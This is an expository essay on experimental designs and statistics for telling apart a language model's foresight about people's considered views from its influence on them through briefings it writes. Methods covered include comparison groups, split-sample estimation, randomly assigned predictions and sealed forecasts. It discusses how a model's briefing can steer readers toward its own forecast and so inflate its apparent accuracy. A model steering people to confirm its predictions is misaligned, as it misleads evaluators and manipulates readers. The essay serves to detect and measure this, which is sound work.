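# Experimental designs that separate a model's prediction of considered views from its influence on them

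## Why a model's prediction of considered views can confirm itself

People often answer a survey question differently after reading about the subject and discussing it with others. Considered endorsement is what a person approves of after a specified process of reading, thinking or discussion. The process is part of the definition because a different one may lead the same person to a different answer.

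A language model can be both the predictor, which forecasts considered endorsement, and the briefing writer, which writes the information and arguments that people reflect on. A person or a formula could also be the predictor. Suppose a model predicts that 70% of a group will back a proposal after reflection, then writes the group's briefing, and 70% do back it. The model may have correctly predicted where reflection would lead, or its briefing may have led people there, in which case someone else's briefing might have produced 50%. Because the group read only one briefing, the match between forecast and outcome fits both explanations equally well.

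### What the predictions are for

The demand for such forecasts comes from proposals that AI should serve what people would want if they were better informed and more reflective, rather than what they ask for today. In the best known of these, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", to the extent that people's wishes, extended in this way, agree. In the simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in the relevant sense Fred wants box B.

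Fred's case is easy to check because anyone can open the boxes. Most questions of value have no such direct test, so the natural check is to explain the conclusion to Fred and see whether he accepts it. Yudkowsky grades extrapolations by their "distance" from a person's present views, where a short distance means the person would readily agree after an explanation. Testing for that agreement therefore involves briefing the person.

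Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, turned the idea into a training plan in "A proposal for importing society's values", published in March 2023 in the newsletter *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Developers would first collect questions on which reasonable people disagree even with the same information, such as how a chatbot should answer someone who asks about abortion. They would hire people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on these questions, and record the discussions and decisions. Each participant would also write a page or two about the experiences and convictions behind their views. The developers would then fine-tune a language model to imitate each participant, given that participant's background text. To answer a new question, copies of the model given different background texts would debate, and a voting rule or some other method would combine their conclusions.

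Simulating a deliberation is attractive because it would be cheaper and faster than holding one. Leike put the cost of a reasonably representative mini-public (a small group of randomly selected citizens who deliberate on an issue) at hundreds of thousands of dollars, while AI developers face millions of value questions. A simulated group could finish in hours or minutes instead of weeks or months. Under the plan, people still make the important decisions, and the simulation provides cheap preliminary answers. Leike imagined a button beside each ChatGPT reply that would let a user contest it, which would start a simulated panel on whether the reply was appropriate.

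In the same plan, the AI also writes what the human participants read. Leike wants AI to do as much of the cognitive work as possible so that people can concentrate on the values. The AI would research the question and draft a Wikipedia-style overview, as neutral as possible, that covers a range of arguments and the scientific uncertainties. People would then think it over, question an AI assistant and talk to one another, perhaps with an AI facilitator.

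Leike lists three ways to score the imitation, and the one closest to the real goal is whether the simulated panel reaches the same decision as a real one. This test is sensible if the real panel got its information elsewhere. If the panel read an overview by the same model, the model could score well by predicting the panel's decision or by influencing it, and a developer who trained the model on that score would reward both. Leike raised a related worry about simulated participants that also applies to real ones. Someone facing an unfamiliar topic needs help getting started, and that help may steer their thinking in a way that shapes the final decision.

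### The deliberative poll

The deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in the 1980s, is a well-established way to measure considered endorsement in a whole public. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, ordinary polls pick up impressions of sound bites and headlines, because most people have little reason to spend time studying a policy. A deliberative poll is meant to reveal what a representative cross-section of the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider the issues in more depth (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026, *DeliberationBench*).

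1. Researchers draw a random, representative sample and survey its members on a set of policy proposals.
2. They invite the same people to a gathering, typically a weekend, and send them briefing materials that lay out the arguments for and against each proposal. The materials go through careful vetting for balance, and the organisers make them public.
3. At the event, participants discuss the proposals in small groups with trained moderators, and each group draws up questions.
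4. Experts and politicians who disagree with one another answer those questions in front of everyone.
5. Participants answer the survey again, and the researchers compare the two sets of answers.

Some polls add surveys in between. In *The Academic debate*, Fishkin and Luskin describe a European poll with a further questionnaire on arrival, which separates the changes that happened at home from those that happened at the event. Without such extra measurements, a poll measures only the combined effect, and nobody can say how much of a shift came from the briefing and how much from the other participants. Even so, a poll has a great advantage as a benchmark for a predictor, because the predictor need not be involved in it. Other people write the briefing, and the experts on stage have a strong incentive to point out what their opponents left out.

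A 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors at Shin-Kori gives an idea of how well models forecast considered views they had no part in forming. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) sampled 498 real first-wave survey records to match the panel's make-up, and had each of six models play those respondents based on their age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated citizens answered the survey, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, and debated in groups of six. Before they read anything, between 29% and 89% of those who took a side wanted to resume construction, depending on the model, compared with 57% of the real panel. After the debates, a majority of the simulated citizens favoured halting construction in all six models, while the real panel still favoured resuming it.

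These forecasts are poor, but they are evidence against only one method of prediction. The simulated discussion was much more limited than the real three-day session, and the models ran with their reasoning turned off. A model that states its forecast directly, without simulating hundreds of citizens, might do better.

The evidence that models change people's views is stronger. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans chat with one of six models, for about ten minutes on average. Three quarters discussed a policy topic, and the rest, the control group, talked about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views, and their answers shifted significantly more than the control group's. These were supposed to be ordinary discussions, and the shifts were smaller than in earlier experiments that instructed models to persuade.

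A model may be poor at predicting what people will conclude after reflection and still influence those who reflect with its help. A correct prediction is then weak evidence that the model can predict considered views, because its influence may have made the prediction come true.

### One model, several jobs: the moral graph study

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) wanted a way to collect people's values and reconcile them into something that could guide a model's training. They recruited 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three contentious requests to a chatbot and was asked what the chatbot should consider in its reply. The requests came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son will not do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the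 January 6th rioters used.

GPT-4 then interviewed the participant. It asked about personal stories, past choices and people the participant admired, to move the conversation from slogans to what the person pays attention to when choosing. From the answers it wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. If a very similar card already existed, the participant saw that one instead. Participants could edit their cards, and 97% ended up with a card.

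The next step was to find out which values people consider wiser than others. Klingefjord and colleagues count a value as wiser than another if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, because the new value clarifies what was important in the old one or balances it with other concerns. People find this hard to judge in the abstract, so GPT-4 turned the comparisons into stories. It grouped values that might be wiser versions of one another, worked out what two of them had in common and what moving from one to the other would clarify, and wrote a story about a fictional person who made that move. In the story for "Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity", the narrator realises that the point of discipline was achievement and personal growth, and that curiosity can drive both more powerfully.

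Participants each read three such stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. Where a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The result, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. The median participant took 15 minutes.

When GPT-4 chose a pair of values and a direction in this study, it was in effect guessing that people would find one value wiser than the other, although nobody had asked it for a forecast. In an earlier description of the process, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, participants got a comparison to judge only if the software could find a value that might be more comprehensive than their own. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 both made the guess and wrote the only argument that people read before they voted on it. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they crafted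 the stories to suggest gains in wisdom.

Participants liked the outcome. In the follow-up survey 89.1% felt well represented. The researchers also showed people their own value in the finished graph beside two neighbours, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position. (In an appendix they describe the 89% differently, as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. That is a stronger claim, since a person can accept a ranking as fair and still prefer their own value. The main text sets out the question in more detail and is probably the safer guide.)

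Given these high figures, the interviews evidently produced cards that people recognised as theirs, and few participants felt that the process had treated them badly. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two comparison studies, with 300 people each, on pol.is, a platform where participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. The moral graph process scored higher on every relevant question. These questions were meant to study legitimacy, and for that purpose the results are decent evidence.

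But approval cannot show that participants would have ranked the values the same way without GPT-4's stories. Someone persuaded by a story will be as content with the resulting graph as someone who already held that view, so approval should be high either way. The graph was also coherent, with only one small cycle. That might be because Americans share a sense of which values are wiser, or because GPT-4 wrote all the stories and had consistent leanings.

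In the missing comparison, some participants would read a story in which a person moves from curiosity to discipline and becomes wiser as a result, or a story about the same pair by a human writer. The arrow would seem to reflect people's own views if their votes stayed the same, but would be largely a product of the writing if their votes changed to match the story. Under the heading of model bias, Klingefjord and colleagues call for more work on how far a convincing story can sway participants, and suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones from users' conversations.

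### Four routes from prediction to outcome

In that study, the influence would come from the content of the stories. A model can also affect the result it predicts in other ways, and an experiment has to deal with each separately.

People may see the prediction. Someone who learns that most people like them end up in favour has a reason to agree, or to resist, before reading any arguments. Leike's button would create this situation openly, since a user could read the simulated panel's conclusion and then join the debate. The moral graph stories came close to it, because each showed a person who had already made the change that the participant was about to judge.

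A briefing may also persuade readers more or less depending on whether they think a model, a ministry or a neighbour wrote it. An experimenter can isolate this effect by keeping the text fixed and changing only the label. Jang and colleagues did this with their simulated citizens, and in all six models fewer of them switched sides when an argument was labelled as a fellow participant's than when it was unlabelled. Because the citizens were simulated, this result illustrates the method but doesn't establish the size of the effect in humans.

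A briefing's content can also favor one view heavily, even if every sentence is true, because its writer chooses which facts to include, which argument comes last and how to frame the question. Briefings are meant to have some influence of this kind, since people who learn something relevant should be able to change their minds. To judge the predictor, we need to know how much of the outcome would have been different if another competent writer had written the briefing.

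Finally, researchers who have seen the prediction can bias the result without influencing the participants. They choose the questions, the time of measurement and the cut-offs, and some choices will favor the prediction. In their follow-up survey, Klingefjord and colleagues counted a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale as agreement. That is a common convention, but a stricter one would have produced lower percentages. Researchers make many such decisions, and those who hope to confirm a prediction can favor the analysis that seems to work without being dishonest.

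No single design blocks all four routes. A sealed prediction is one that researchers record before anyone writes the briefing and keep hidden until they have measured endorsement. This stops participants from reacting to the prediction and researchers from fitting their measures to it, but the model can still write a briefing that moves people towards what it predicted. Blinding means keeping participants or staff from knowing something that could change their behaviour. Hiding the author removes the effect of the author's name, but the wording can still influence participants.

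To test how the predictor's wording affects participants' views, an experiment needs text that the predictor neither wrote nor selected, such as briefings by human writers or opposing parties, or held-out sources. Such text doesn't help if participants learn the forecast, or if researchers choose their outcome measure after seeing it.

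## How to measure foresight and influence as separate quantities

An experimenter can randomly assign part of a group to read the predicting model's briefing and the rest to read a briefing by someone else. Because the assignment is random, the two parts would have reached about the same views if they had all read the same text. Any difference larger than sampling noise is therefore an effect of which briefing they read.

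Each question yields three percentages. The prediction, p, is the share of people the model predicts will endorse a proposal after reflection. Y(m) is the share who endorse it after reading the model's briefing. Y(h) is the share who endorse it after reading the comparison briefing, written by a human in the simplest case.

Foresight error is p − Y(h), the amount by which the prediction missed among people the model did not brief. The self-confirmation slope, β, is the fraction of this gap that disappears when people read the model's briefing instead:

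Y(m) = Y(h) + β(p − Y(h))

If β is 0, the model's readers end up where the comparison group did. If β is 1, they end up exactly where the model predicted. Subtracting both sides from p gives the error that an observer would record who saw only the model's readers:

p − Y(m) = (p − Y(h)) − β(p − Y(h)) = (1 − β)(p − Y(h))

Squaring this gives:

(p − Y(m))² = (1 − β)² (p − Y(h))²

The squared error under the model's own briefing is therefore the squared foresight error times (1 − β)². When β is 0.5, it is a quarter of the squared foresight error, and when β is 0.8, it is 4%.

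Suppose the model predicts 70%, the comparison group reaches 50% and the model's readers reach 66%. The foresight error is 20 points. The model's briefing moved its readers 16 points toward the prediction, so β is 16/20, or 0.8. Someone who looked only at the model's readers would see an error of 4 points and conclude that the model forecasts well.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (*Performative Prediction*, 2023) give a general version of this split for any model whose predictions influence the data. The error after deployment equals the error the model would have had under the old conditions, plus the change in error that deployment caused. They call reducing the old-conditions error "learning" and moving the data towards the predictions "steering". In the example, with the comparison briefing standing in for the old conditions, learning left an error of 400 squared points and steering removed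 384 of them, leaving 16.

A high β is much less troubling when the forecast was already good. If the comparison group had reached 68% and the model's readers 69.6%, β would again be 0.8, but the briefing would have moved people by only 1.6 points. If the model's readers had instead stayed at 66%, the briefing would have moved people 2 points away from the prediction, for a β of −1.

| Prediction | Comparison group | Model's readers | Foresight error | Error under own briefing | β |
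|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50 | 66 | 20 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 70 | 68 | 69.6 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 70 | 68 | 66 | 2 | 4 | −1 |

Without a comparison group, an observer could not tell the top row from the bottom row. β is not enough by itself either, because it is a ratio, and a trivial shift produces a large value when the foresight error is small. Researchers should report both the shift and the foresight error.

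A negative slope can occur even when a system works as intended. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention a system in Wisconsin that warns schools which pupils are likely to drop out. If the warnings work, some of those pupils will stay, making the predictions less accurate.

An exact match between the prediction p and the outcome Y(m) is also informative, because in the linear equation above it occurs only if the prediction was right about the comparison group or β is 1. A near miss, such as 66% against 70%, requires neither. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed in the 1950s that at least one forecast can still come true after its publication changes people's behaviour, provided the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

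### Which briefing the prediction is about

A model might predict 70% because its forecast accounts for the expected persuasive effect of a briefing it will write itself. That could be an excellent forecast of Y(m), in which case p − Y(h) would not measure forecasting error. The request for a prediction therefore has to specify which briefing to assume.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) explain why this helps in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. In one example, a government imposes social distancing whenever forecasters expect many Covid cases, and distancing prevents those cases. A forecast of many cases then leads to few, and a forecast of few leads to many, so no single forecast can be right. Separate forecasts for each policy can be right, because the forecast affects the outcome only through the policy. The equivalent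 here is to ask the model to predict endorsement after the comparison briefing and, if of interest, to make a separate prediction of endorsement after its own briefing.

Boeken and colleagues also prove that the usual scoring rules, which reward forecasters for accuracy, can still reward wrong answers in this situation. A forecaster may gain by using the forecast to influence which condition comes about. Random assignment to briefings prevents this, since no forecast can affect who reads which text. The model could still make its second prediction come true by the way it writes, so the foresight score should be based on the prediction about the comparison briefing.

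### Sampling noise makes influence look larger

Estimating β by regressing the shift, Y(m) − Y(h), on the gap, p − Y(h), across many questions makes sampling error in Y(h) look like influence, because Y(h) appears in both quantities. If the comparison group happens to contain too few supporters of a proposal, the gap and the shift both look too big by the same number of points.

Call the true gap g and the noise in the comparison group's result e. The measured gap is g − e and the measured shift is βg − e. Let V be the variance of the true gaps across questions and σ² the variance of the noise, and suppose the noise is unrelated to the gaps. The covariance of shift and gap is then βV + σ², and the variance of the gap is V + σ². A regression slope is the first divided by the second:

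estimated β = (βV + σ²) / (V + σ²)

With V = 100 and σ² = 25, a true β of 0 would be estimated as 25/125, or 0.2, so a briefing with no tendency to confirm the prediction would seem to close a fifth of the gap. These values are realistic, because a σ² of 25 means a standard error of 5 points, which is about what a sample of 100 people gives when opinion is evenly divided. A true β of 0.8 would be estimated as 0.84, and a true β of 1 would be estimated correctly, so the bias is worst for models that have no influence. Noise in Y(m) makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because it appears only in the shift.

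A similar problem has long been known in medical research. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) describes trials of blood pressure drugs in which patients with the highest initial readings seemed to benefit most. Some of those readings were high by chance and would have fallen anyway, and the pattern disappeared under a suitable analysis. When the change in blood pressure (the later reading minus the initial one) is regressed on the initial reading, the error in the initial reading enters the two variables with opposite signs and biases the slope downwards. In the regression for β, the error enters both variables with the same sign, so it biases the slope upwards.

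One correction, which Chiolero and colleagues credit to Blomqvist, uses k, the noise's share of the total variance. With the sign adapted to this case, the corrected slope is (estimated β − k)/(1 − k). Here k is 25/125, or 0.2, so an estimate of 0.2 becomes 0 and an estimate of 0.84 becomes 0.8. In their simulations, the method was accurate on average if the researcher knew the amount of noise, and biased otherwise. Analysts of online experiments make a similar correction when they compare a treatment's effects on two measures taken from the same customers. They usually estimate the covariance of the sampling errors and subtract it, according to *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026).

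For a simple survey, the standard formula estimates the noise variance σ² reasonably well from the sample size. After group discussion, the formula probably understates σ², because people who have talked together tend to give similar answers.

### Splitting the comparison group

A different remedy does not require estimating the noise. Volpe (2026), in *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions*, studies how strongly people conform to what they expect their peers to do. Researchers see only what a limited number of peers did, which is a noisy measure of that expectation. Volpe splits each group at random and uses the average of one half as an instrument for the average of the other. An instrument is a variable that is related to the true quantity but not to the error in measuring it.

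Applied to briefings, the procedure is as follows.

1. For each question, split the comparison group at random into halves A and B.
2. Compute the gap between the prediction and each half's endorsement.
3. Compute the shift as Y(m) minus the endorsement of half A.
4. Across questions, divide the covariance between this shift and B's gap by the covariance between A's gap and B's gap.

Since the noise in A is unrelated to the noise in B, the numerator is βV and the denominator is V, so the ratio is β. The researcher can then swap the halves and average the two results to make full use of the data.

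Small departures from this method bias the estimate. If the researcher computes the shift from the whole comparison group to reduce noise, B's noise enters both the shift and the instrument. In the example with no influence, where each half has a noise variance of 50, the method would then give 0.25, which is worse than the naive regression. Regressing A's shift directly on B's gap is also a mistake, because it replaces the upward bias with a downward one, as Chiolero and colleagues point out for repeated measurements in medicine. A true β of 0.8 would come out as 80/150, or about 0.53.

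Volpe's simulations suggest that the bias in ordinary regression is large enough to be worth correcting. With a true effect of 0.5, ordinary regression overstated it fivefold in groups of 100 and twofold in groups of 500, and the bias became small only at around 5,000. Adding more groups of the same size improved the split-group estimates but not ordinary regression. His model is nonlinear, so the size of the bias does not carry over to briefings, but the reason for it does. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion using the jackknife, a related technique that keeps only the variation shared by people in the same experiment. Its estimates become accurate as the number of experiments grows, even if each one stays small.

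The split works only if the two halves have independent errors. They do in Volpe's model, because people respond to what they expect of others, not to others' actual choices. But participants in a deliberative poll respond to one another. If one talkative member wins over a table of ten and the table is split evenly between the halves, that member's influence produces a shared error in both. The researcher should therefore assign each discussion group as a whole to one half.

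Volpe also warns that estimates become unreliable when the halves are too small to correlate with each other. They are also unreliable when the model forecasts well, because the true gaps, and therefore the denominator, are close to zero. β may then be impossible to estimate, but it matters less because there is little forecasting error for the model's influence to hide.

The halves also give a better estimate of the foresight error. Squaring a noisy gap overstates the squared error by the noise variance, σ², on average. If σ is 5 points, a true gap of 20 points would give about 425 instead of 400. Multiplying half A's gap by half B's gives the correct squared error on average, because the noise in the two gaps is independent.

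### When the effect of a prediction cannot be recovered

Even a well-estimated β doesn't show whether the prediction contributed to the shift. A model that leans towards regulation might overestimate how many people will support regulation and also write briefings that favour it. Its readers would then move towards its predictions, and β would be positive, even if the model wrote every briefing without making a forecast.

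The remedy depends on what causes the slant. If the model slants its briefings to fit its forecasts, hiding the forecast from the briefing writer may be enough. If the same bias shapes both the forecasts and the briefings, hiding the forecast will change nothing, and someone else has to write the briefing.

To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to know what would have happened if the same model had predicted something else. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study when researchers can learn this from records of past predictions and outcomes. In one of their examples, a bank predicts which borrowers will default and charges the risky ones more interest, which makes them more likely to default. The borrower's features affect the outcome both directly and through the prediction.

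Their central negative result is that the data cannot in general separate these two paths if the prediction is a fixed function of the features. Everyone with the same features gets the same prediction, so there is no record of how such a person would have fared under a different one. Suppose the prediction always equals some feature x, and the outcome is always 1.5x. The whole outcome may come from the feature, or from the prediction, or the feature may contribute x and the prediction 0.5x. All these explanations fit the data perfectly, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish them. In one of their simulations, a model trained on such records relied entirely on the prediction to explain the outcome, and then did badly when the researchers switched to a different predictor.

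If a language model always gives the same forecast for a given question and population, researchers can use the comparison group to learn what happens with a different briefing, but not what the model would have written if it had forecast 30% instead of 70%.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three conditions that can restore the answer.

When chance partly determines a prediction, people with the same features get different predictions, and researchers can compare their outcomes to measure the prediction's influence. The comparison only covers predictions that had some chance of occurring, so if they all fall between 65% and 75%, researchers learn little about what a prediction of 30% would do. In simulations based on census data, with 200,000 training examples, even slight random noise in the predictions was enough to estimate this influence.

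An **overparameterized predictor** is more complex than the process by which features directly affect outcomes. Suppose the direct effect is linear in x, but the prediction also depends on x². Any dependence of the outcomes on x² must then come through the prediction. This argument assumes that the researcher knows how complex the direct process can be, and that the prediction's effect adds to the direct effect.

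Some predictors give only a few discrete answers, such as "majority in favour" or "majority against". The features they use usually change gradually, so a sudden jump in outcomes where the answer switches is evidence of the prediction's effect. This result holds only near the switching point unless we assume that the effects of the features and the prediction on outcomes are additive.

Randomization looks by far the most useful for considered views, because an experimenter can choose which prediction the briefing writer receives. Nobody knows the functional form that connects a question and a population to what people conclude after reflection, and an experiment will have dozens or hundreds of questions, not 200,000.

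All of these results also assume that one person's prediction does not affect another person's outcome, which fails if people discuss their briefings across experimental groups. They further assume that the influence comes entirely through the prediction. A language model influences readers through its text, and two models that both predict 70% may write very different briefings, so an experiment has to vary the prediction while keeping the writer the same.

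### Giving the briefing writer a random prediction

The experimenter draws a number at random, say 30 or 70, and gives it to the model as the forecast for a group. The model writes a briefing with this forecast in view. Participants read the briefing without seeing the number, and the experimenter then measures what they endorse.

Suppose that 61% endorse the proposal when the assigned prediction is 70, and 49% when it is 30. Raising the prediction by 40 points raised endorsement by 12 points, so the effect is 12/40, or an average of 0.3 points of endorsement per point of prediction. This estimate needs no comparison group, and it avoids the bias described above because the experimenter knows the assigned number exactly.

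A comparison group can still show whether the model's briefings change support regardless of the prediction assigned. If the linear equation holds with a β of 0.3, both results imply a Y(h) of about 57%. If a real comparison group reached 57%, the assigned predictions would fully explain both results. If it reached only 50%, the equation would predict 56% and 44%, and both actual results would be 5 points higher. The briefings would then be raising support by 5 points whatever number the model received, because they favor one side or perhaps because they give people better information.

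The experimenter needs several briefings for each assigned number, because a model given the same instructions twice will write two different texts, and one may contain a more memorable example. The experimenter should also treat both briefings and readers as sources of chance variation.

The method may also understate the influence of a model's real forecasts. A model that would have predicted 70% might find an assigned 30% implausible and ignore it. Assigned numbers closer to the model's own forecast are more believable, but they produce smaller differences, which are harder to detect. A model might also infer that it is being tested and write more neutrally than usual. An effect of 0.3 measures the response to a number supplied from outside, which may differ from the response to a conclusion the model reached itself.

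*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports an experiment with randomly assigned predictions, though without briefings. In each of five rounds, 201 people chose between taking two boxes and taking only Box B. Box A always held a dollar. Box B held three dollars if a supposed AI had predicted that the person would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. The AI always predicted one box for some participants and two for the others, and everyone saw the prediction after each round. The predictions' accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% although they never changed. Because the groups were nearly equal in size, taking one box was, by the end, just under 20 points more common among people predicted to take one box than among those predicted to take two.

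The AI became more accurate because its predictions changed people's choices, though accuracy alone would have suggested that it was learning. The influence worked at least partly through money. When the AI always predicted two boxes, Box B was always empty, and people who chose only Box B earned nothing that round. The experiment shows that arbitrary predictions can become more accurate through their effects, but it is much weaker evidence about how well a forecast persuades people.

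This kind of research has its longest record in studies of teachers. Hill and Jones (2021), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom*, describe a 1968 experiment in which Rosenthal and Jacobson told teachers that certain pupils, in fact chosen at random, had more academic potential. Those pupils' test scores improved more than their classmates' did. Rosenthal failed to repeat the result at another school, and only slightly more than a third of later replications found a statistically significant effect.

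Hill and Jones then estimated the effect in North Carolina schools without assigning expectations. They measured how optimistic each teacher had been about pupils in other years and used this as an instrument for the teacher's expectation of a current pupil. A teacher who rated a pupil one level higher on a four-level scale raised the pupil's score by about 0.07 standard deviations. Jussim and Harber (2005), in *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, had also concluded from 35 years of research that such effects exist but are typically small. According to Jussim's chapter *Teacher Expectations*, teachers' expectations predict achievement mainly because they are accurate.

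In classrooms, then, foresight accounts for most of the match between prediction and outcome. This may not be true of briefings, because an opinion on an unfamiliar policy can change in an afternoon, whereas a pupil's test score depends on years of schooling. The briefing may also be most of what the reader knows about the policy.

### What a positive slope can mean

The classroom studies also show why a self-fulfilling prediction can be good, since a pupil who is given harder material and learns it has made a real gain. According to Hill and Jones, Rosenthal thought high expectations work in four ways: teachers create a warmer climate, give feedback more closely tied to performance, offer harder material and provide more chances to succeed.

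A model's briefing may work the same way. Suppose the human writer in the earlier example overlooked a good study showing that the proposal is cheap, and the model's briefing included it. People who read the study move from 50% to 66%, and β is 0.8. The model correctly predicted what better-informed people would think, and the difference arose because the human briefing left out the study. A model that reached the same 66% by leaving out the proposal's main drawback would get the same β and foresight error. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by examining the briefings, including their accuracy and what they omit.

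Assigning the model random predictions helps with part of this problem. The case for a proposal does not get stronger because an experimenter drew 70 instead of 30, so a briefing that is better under one number should also be better under the other. If readers in the two conditions still end up 12 points apart, the model is fitting its text to the forecast, which is much harder to defend than a difference from the human briefing. A model could have a β of 0.8 against human writers and an effect of only 0.3 from assigned predictions. The remainder might come from a constant lean, better information or the model discounting the assigned number.

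The comparison figure also depends on who wrote the comparison briefing. If endorsement among a second human writer's readers had been 62%, the same prediction of 70% would have a foresight error of 8 points instead of 20, and the same 66% among the model's readers would give a β of 0.5 instead of 0.8. Each writer's result is what people endorse after one particular process of reflection, not the truth about what they value. A dull briefing that changed nobody's mind would give even the no-change forecast (that people will endorse afterwards what they endorsed before) a foresight error of zero.

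## Recording predictions before the briefing exists

The foresight error, p − Y(h), measures a model's predictive accuracy only if nobody could adjust p after seeing how people responded. Sealing the prediction before people respond ensures this.

1. The researchers freeze the model version, prompts, settings, questions, population and scoring rule.
2. The model gives a share or a probability for each question.
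3. The researchers seal and time-stamp these forecasts.
4. Someone writes the briefing.
5. Participants read it, and the researchers measure what they endorse.
6. The researchers open the forecasts and score every one of them.

The first step is harder with a language model than with a human forecaster, because a small change in the prompt can change the answer and researchers can try hundreds of prompts in an afternoon. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) lists what researchers should write down beforehand, including the prompts, the settings that control randomness, the rules for extracting a valid answer, and the rule for choosing the model. Its protocol also requires researchers to commit to these choices before the release of the model whose results will count, so they cannot tune their prompts to it.

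The forecast assumes a briefing that has not been written yet, so the request can only describe it, for instance as two pages by a policy journalist covering the main arguments on both sides. The forecast is an average over the briefings such a writer might produce, and some of its error will come from the writer's choices.

Researchers should store the forecasts as well as the instructions for producing them, because the model may later become unavailable. In *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, a study covering 125 countries, the researchers had to run a late test on a newer model because Anthropic had retired the original one.

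A public registry provides a trustworthy date, but participants or staff might read the entry. Researchers can instead publish a hash, a short string that a standard algorithm computes from the file containing the predictions. Once they release the file, anyone can recompute the hash to check for edits, since even a tiny edit would change it. The file should also include some random text, because a forecast for one question in whole percentages has only 101 possible values, and someone could otherwise hash them all until one matched.

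Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, followed most of this procedure with an annual survey of Baltimore residents, though without a briefing. After finishing the 2026 questionnaire but before sending it out, they used GPT-4.1 to simulate each of the 1,271 people who had taken part in 2025, based on their demographic details and their answers to 258 questions. The simulations covered 22 questions that were not in the 2025 survey. The researchers registered the forecasts, prompt, tests and thresholds for success on 8 July, before 1,161 residents answered the real survey.

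The forecasts ranked the questions by average answer in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The typical error was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.98, so sampling noise explains very little of the model's shortfall.

### Scoring the forecasts

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. The Brier score is a standard proper rule for yes-or-no events. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better.

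Suppose a model's real estimate is a 70% chance that a majority will endorse a proposal. If it reports 0.7, it will score 0.09 if the majority appears and 0.49 if not, for an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting certainty would give an expected score of 0.30, and reporting 0.5 would give 0.25. In general, if the model believes r and reports q, its expected score is:

(q − r)² + r(1 − r)

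The first term is zero only when q equals r. The second is the uncertainty in the event, which the model cannot reduce by changing its report. Under absolute error, however, an honest report of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.42 and a report of 1 has an expected score of 0.30, so the model does better by exaggerating.

Squared error works the same way for shares. If we treat the predicted share p as the probability that a randomly chosen participant endorses the proposal, the average Brier score across participants is (p − Y)² + Y(1 − Y), where Y is the actual share. With a prediction of 70% and a result of 50%, the score is 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29. The 0.04 is the squared foresight error, and the 0.25 depends only on how divided the participants are.

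Shares are usually better to record than majorities. A model that predicts 51% when the result is 49% has the majority wrong but is almost exactly right about opinion. Recording a range also helps. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked six models for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. Five models' ranges contained it between about 75% and 83% of the time, so their stated uncertainty was about right. The ranges from GPT-5.1, the oldest model, contained it 65% of the time.

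### What sealing prevents, and what it leaves open

Dropping inconvenient questions can do as much damage as the more obvious abuse of revising a forecast after the fact. Suppose a model gives each of ten proposals a 70% chance of majority support, and six get it. Its average Brier score is 0.25, the same as if it had answered 50% every time. If the researchers then discard two of the four misses because they now find the wording unclear, the average falls to 0.19 and the model appears to have some skill.

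With a sealed list, readers can see which questions are missing. Bafna and colleagues registered six main hypotheses, and two failed. GPT-4.1 could not reliably rank the questions by how much people's answers varied, or by how conservatives and liberals differed. Without the registration, they could have left both out without readers knowing. Researchers can still change their plans after sealing them, but readers can see the changes. The climate study, for example, lists five departures from its registered plan. The number of sealed files must also be public, since a researcher could otherwise seal one forecast of 30% and another of 70% and open whichever turned out better.

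Even with these precautions, a model that writes a briefing weeks later, in a new conversation and without the sealed file, can probably arrive at nearly the same forecast again. When Vivalt sent the models identical requests a second time, the new forecasts correlated with the old ones at about 0.97 on average. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts changed by about 0.01 standard deviations between runs, while they missed the actual results by about 0.1. Those were forecasts of economic trials, and forecasts of opinion may be less stable.

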